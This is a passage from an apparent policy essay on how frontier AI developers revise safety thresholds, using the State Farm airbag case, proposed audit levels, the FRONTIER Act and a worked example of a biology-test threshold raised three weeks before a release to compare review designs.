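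A simpler remedy is for developers to pay into a common fund from which a public body pays a reviewer it has picked. But few people understand frontier models well, many of those who do have worked for the developers, and each conflict-of-interest rule shrinks the pool. Assigned reviewers would also need access to information, since a well-paid, independent expert who sees only the tests the company selected may do worse than a less independent one with METR's access.

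### Whether anyone can reject bad reasons

American law has well-developed rules for when a procedure constrains a government agency's decisions. In 1977 the Transportation Department required new cars to protect people automatically in a crash, with either airbags or seatbelts that fastened themselves. Carmakers then planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of cars, mostly a type that people could easily detach and leave off. In 1981, under a new president, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration cancelled the requirement because it no longer expected large safety benefits.

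The Supreme Court rejected that explanation in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). If detachable belts were the problem, the agency could have required airbags, and all nine justices agreed that it had not explained why it didn't. Five also thought the agency had dismissed the benefits of automatic belts too quickly.

The Court asked whether the agency had examined the relevant evidence, considered the important aspects of the problem and connected the facts to its choice. It didn't decide how safe cars should be. The agency could defend its decision only with the reasons it gave at the time, not with better ones its lawyers supplied later. Cancelling a rule also required as good an explanation as adopting one. The case went back to the agency, and in 1984 the Transportation Department issued a new rule that phased in automatic protection unless enough states passed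 seatbelt laws.

A reviewer could ask the same questions of a developer that raises a threshold. Did it consider keeping the old threshold and releasing the model only to vetted customers? Does the study it cites cover models as capable as the one being released? Four of the justices noted that a new administration may legitimately weigh costs and benefits differently. A company's management may also become more willing to accept risk, but it should then say so instead of presenting the change as a scientific finding.

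A duty to give reasons is weak unless some body can reject them, because otherwise a bad explanation has the same legal effect as a good one. The airbag requirement would have stayed cancelled if the agency had only needed to publish its reasons. Someone also has to be able to bring a challenge. State Farm, an insurer that pays claims when people are hurt in cars, sued over the airbag decision, but under the state AI laws neither an insurer nor a rival laboratory could sue to overturn a developer's new threshold.

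This kind of review is slow. About 20 months passed between the cancellation and the Supreme Court's judgment. The legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that demanding courts led the agency to write fewer safety standards and rely more on recalls, which were easier to defend. An AI developer that expected similarly demanding review might stop updating bad thresholds. A small specialised panel with a deadline of a few weeks would avoid much of this, though its judgements would be rougher than a court's.

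### Whether loosening needs more consent than tightening

Anthropic follows the same steps whether it is tightening or loosening its policy. A policy could instead let management tighten a threshold immediately but require an outside body's consent to loosen it. This would put the extra burden on the changes a company is most likely to make for its own convenience.

A strict threshold that can't easily be undone is also risky for the company, so managers may never adopt it. SB 53 similarly gives them a reason to promise less. One solution is to let a company adopt a precaution that lapses after six months unless the company makes it permanent.

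Some revisions are hard to classify because they are stricter for some models and looser for others. A workable test is to apply the old and new versions to every model the company has or is about to finish. If the new version would permit weaker safeguards for any of them, the revision counts as loosening.

The FRONTIER Act has this asymmetry backwards. The Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold, which would exempt some developers, but couldn't lower it. The bill would also require officials to consider better algorithms, which are usually a reason to lower the threshold.

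### Who can amend the procedure

These protections are only as strong as the rule for removing them. If a board can abolish a reviewer's veto by an ordinary vote, it will probably do so the first time the veto blocks something the board wants. The amendment rule therefore has to protect both the reviewer's powers and itself from being changed by an ordinary vote.

Entrenching a procedure could lock in a bad one. The US Constitution uses a milder method for congressional pay. Under the Twenty-seventh Amendment, a change takes effect only after the next House election, so members can't vote themselves an immediate rise. A safety policy could similarly delay any weakening of its review procedure until after the next major release. The company could still fix a bad procedure, but the weaker rules wouldn't apply to the model it is about to release. If the company releases models every two months,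 a six-month delay would work better than waiting for one release.

Reviewers' methods need less protection, and some should expire. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to revoke a private verifier's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes such verifiers, praises the bill for not fixing one testing method in law.

### Keeping some substantive floors

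Even an independent, well-informed reviewer with the power to say no needs a standard for when to refuse, and a substantive floor provides one. The floor still applies if a new government replaces every reviewer, or if a company has only two days to decide. It can be a number or a general aim like the Clean Air Act's, which goes out of date slowly but needs interpretation.

Anterola and colleagues describe a way to find such numbers. They start with companies' existing wording and look for the least demanding commitment compatible with all of it. Then they choose a measurement, fix the conditions under which evaluators take it, and state the result that should trigger safeguards. For AI research, the resulting floor is progress at least five times as fast as the earlier trend over at least three months.

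They applied it to Claude Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's index of benchmark scores:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 16 points more than Claude 3 Opus, which came out 357 days earlier. This sets the trend.
- Mythos Preview also scored 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5, but only 134 days separated them.
- Progress was therefore 357/134 = 2.66 times as fast as the trend, well short of five.

Anyone with the published scores can repeat this, which they couldn't do with a phrase like "substantially accelerating". But a minimum that every company has already accepted tends to be low. Here it would require nothing even at a pace above Anthropic's standard of double speed, although Anthropic also requires that AI plausibly caused much of the increase.

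For hacking, the proposed floor applies when a model's rate of completing a simulated 32-step attack is distinguishable from zero. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky attempt doesn't trigger the floor. But with the type of interval they chose, one success always meets this requirement. Requiring the lower end to be above 1 percent would fix this, because one success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25 percent and two give 2.5 percent. Missing a real capability may be the more dangerous error, because a model that succeeds in 5 percent of attempts would still fail ten times in a row about 60 percent of the time.

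For biological weapons, they concluded that nobody can yet justify a numerical threshold, because no single existing test covers the whole process, has been broadly validated and can still distinguish between the best models. This result makes the method more credible, since a procedure that always produced a number would sometimes produce one without enough evidence.

These numbers will become outdated as well. Of the models compared, none released before April 2026 completed the simulated attack, but Mythos Preview, released that month, has since completed it in six of ten attempts. A test with a fixed computing budget will also understate what attackers can do as computing gets cheaper.

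Drafters can't stop a number from becoming outdated, but they can consider whether it will become too strict or too lenient. Numbers that become too strict are safer to entrench. For example, when every new model can complete the simulated attack, the hacking floor will apply to all of them. Some of the safeguards may then be unnecessary, but no dangerous model will avoid them. A compute threshold becomes too lenient, because better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less compute.

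Anterola and colleagues say their hacking floor can be verified now but not yet enforced, because no regulator can audit companies against a shared floor and penalise those that miss it.

### Three proposals for stronger checking

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of audit, so that readers know how much confidence a result deserves.

| Level | Length | Rough cost | What it can catch | What it can miss |
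|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice |
| 2 | Months | $1 million or more | Cherry-picked results, sloppy safety work | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment | Sabotaged monitoring systems |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception by a well-resourced company | Entirely new methods of evasion |

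They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The third and fourth were not yet feasible in January 2026. At the third level, someone other than the developer has to pay. The cost estimates are rough, but even $1 million is only 1 percent of a $100 million training run.

A better audit makes the facts more certain but doesn't give anyone the power to act on them. A second-level auditor could reproduce a company's tests and find that it had quoted only the favourable ones, but the company could still release the model. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions stop being true. This would constrain the company more if customers or a law required a current audit, because raising a threshold could void the old one until the auditor had examined the change.

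Regulatory markets give the reviewer more authority, because the private regulators Hadfield and Clark propose could impose requirements and collect fines. But the government fixes the outcome and regulators compete to find the best procedure for reaching it, which is nearly the reverse of fixing a procedure and leaving the threshold open.

The FRONTIER Act borrows from both proposals. Each year an auditor would check whether a large developer had followed its own framework. For the very largest developers, a licensed verifier would also assess whether the framework was adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This standard is substantive, but it would be easier to meet for a company that expects its model to cure diseases. If a verified model proved inadequately protected, the verifier would lose its licence unless it had identified the problem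 and recommended an adequate fix, and the developer was to blame for not making it. That gives verifiers a strong reason to put objections in writing. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, notes that the Commerce Department would intervene only when a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, so a verifier's criticism might not stop a release.

Bodkin and colleagues propose examining staff instead of documents. An auditor would pick a piece of research, study it without warning the staff responsible, and then question them at short notice. They couldn't use AI to answer. Together, they would have to explain the design, code, process and results, but not things nobody in the field understands, such as why the model behaves as it does internally. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until they could explain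 it.

A modest number of random audits can reveal a widespread problem. If staff would fail on a quarter of projects, 17 audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on only 5 percent, the same chance takes 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues report evidence of this problem in open-source AI projects, where reviewers wrote far fewer comments per line of code in 2026 than in early 2024. For code with signs of AI use, the rate fell to 36 percent of its earlier level. But open-source projects may differ from frontier companies, and reviewers may have moved to other ways of checking.

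Nobody has tried these audits yet, but they would also be useful for the people who sign off a risk assessment. Half an hour of questions might have shown how carelessly the Nimrod's independent adviser had read the reports. But an executive could understand an assessment fully and still make a reckless decision.

### A threshold raised three weeks before a release

The developer in the earlier example has a framework that requires a filter for any model that scores above 40 on a biology test. Its new model scores 45 and is due for release on June 22, but the filter won't be ready until September 1. On June 1 the developer decides to raise the threshold to 50.

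The change might be correct, perhaps because a new laboratory study shows that models scoring below 50 give novices no useful help. Or the company may just want to meet its launch date. Outsiders can't tell which is true on June 1, so a good design has to handle both cases.

If a procedure requires a company to publish its reasons within 30 days of changing a threshold, the company could change the threshold on June 1, release the model on June 22 and publish its reasons on July 1. Critics would then learn of the new threshold nine days after the release. The procedure would record the decision without delaying it, whether or not the change was justified.

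If the procedure requires publication 30 days in advance, the new threshold can't take effect until July 1, so the release is delayed by nine days. If the study is flawed, experts may notice in time and embarrass the company into waiting for the filter. If they don't notice, or the company ignores them, it releases the model.

**Independent review.** If the company has to wait for a six-week review, the earliest release is July 13, three weeks late. An advisory review adds only that delay and a better record, unless the reviewer can also reject the change and so hold the model back until the filter is ready. The obvious question, as in *State Farm*, is whether the company considered an alternative, such as releasing the model only to vetted laboratories until September.

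Reviewers make mistakes, so suppose this one approves 80 percent of correct revisions and 20 percent of bad ones. A correct revision then delays the company by 21 days if the reviewer approves it and 71 if the reviewer doesn't, or 31 days on average (0.8 × 21 + 0.2 × 71). The review also stops four out of five bad revisions. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm the bad revisions would do, but for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, a month's delay seems worthwhile.

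**A default of no change** matters if the reviewer hasn't reached a conclusion by July 13. If no answer counts as approval, the company can release the model, so it gains by sending its data late. If the old threshold stays in force until someone approves the new one, late data hurts only the company. But a correct revision could then be delayed until September if the evidence for it is ambiguous.

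Suppose a law sets a fixed floor by forbidding the release of any model that scores above 42 without the filter. The company has to wait until September 1, however good its new study is, and must keep fitting the filter to later models until somebody amends the law. A floor at 60 wouldn't affect this release. It would matter only if the company raised its own threshold above 60, say to 55 next year and 65 the year after, because any model scoring above 60 would still need the filter. Floors probably work best at a level like 60, where nearly everyone agrees the danger is real, with reviewers handling the disputed cases below it.

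| Design | If the revision is unjustified | If the revision is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons within 30 days | Released June 22 | No delay |
| Publication in advance | Released July 1, unless critics shame the company into waiting | Nine days late |
| Review that can only advise | Released July 13, unless the company takes the advice | Three weeks late |
| Review that can reject, with no change by default | Usually held until September 1 | Three weeks late, or ten if the reviewer is wrong or undecided |
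| Floor at 42 | Held until September 1 | Ten weeks late, and later models also need the filter |

Most of the delay to a correct revision comes from proposing it late. If the company had had its study in April, it could have published the new threshold then, completed the six-week review before June and released the model on time. Advance notice and review therefore cause little delay for a developer that revises its thresholds when it learns something, compared with one that revises them when a launch is in danger. Sometimes a company really does learn something important three weeks before a release, and it will also have to wait.
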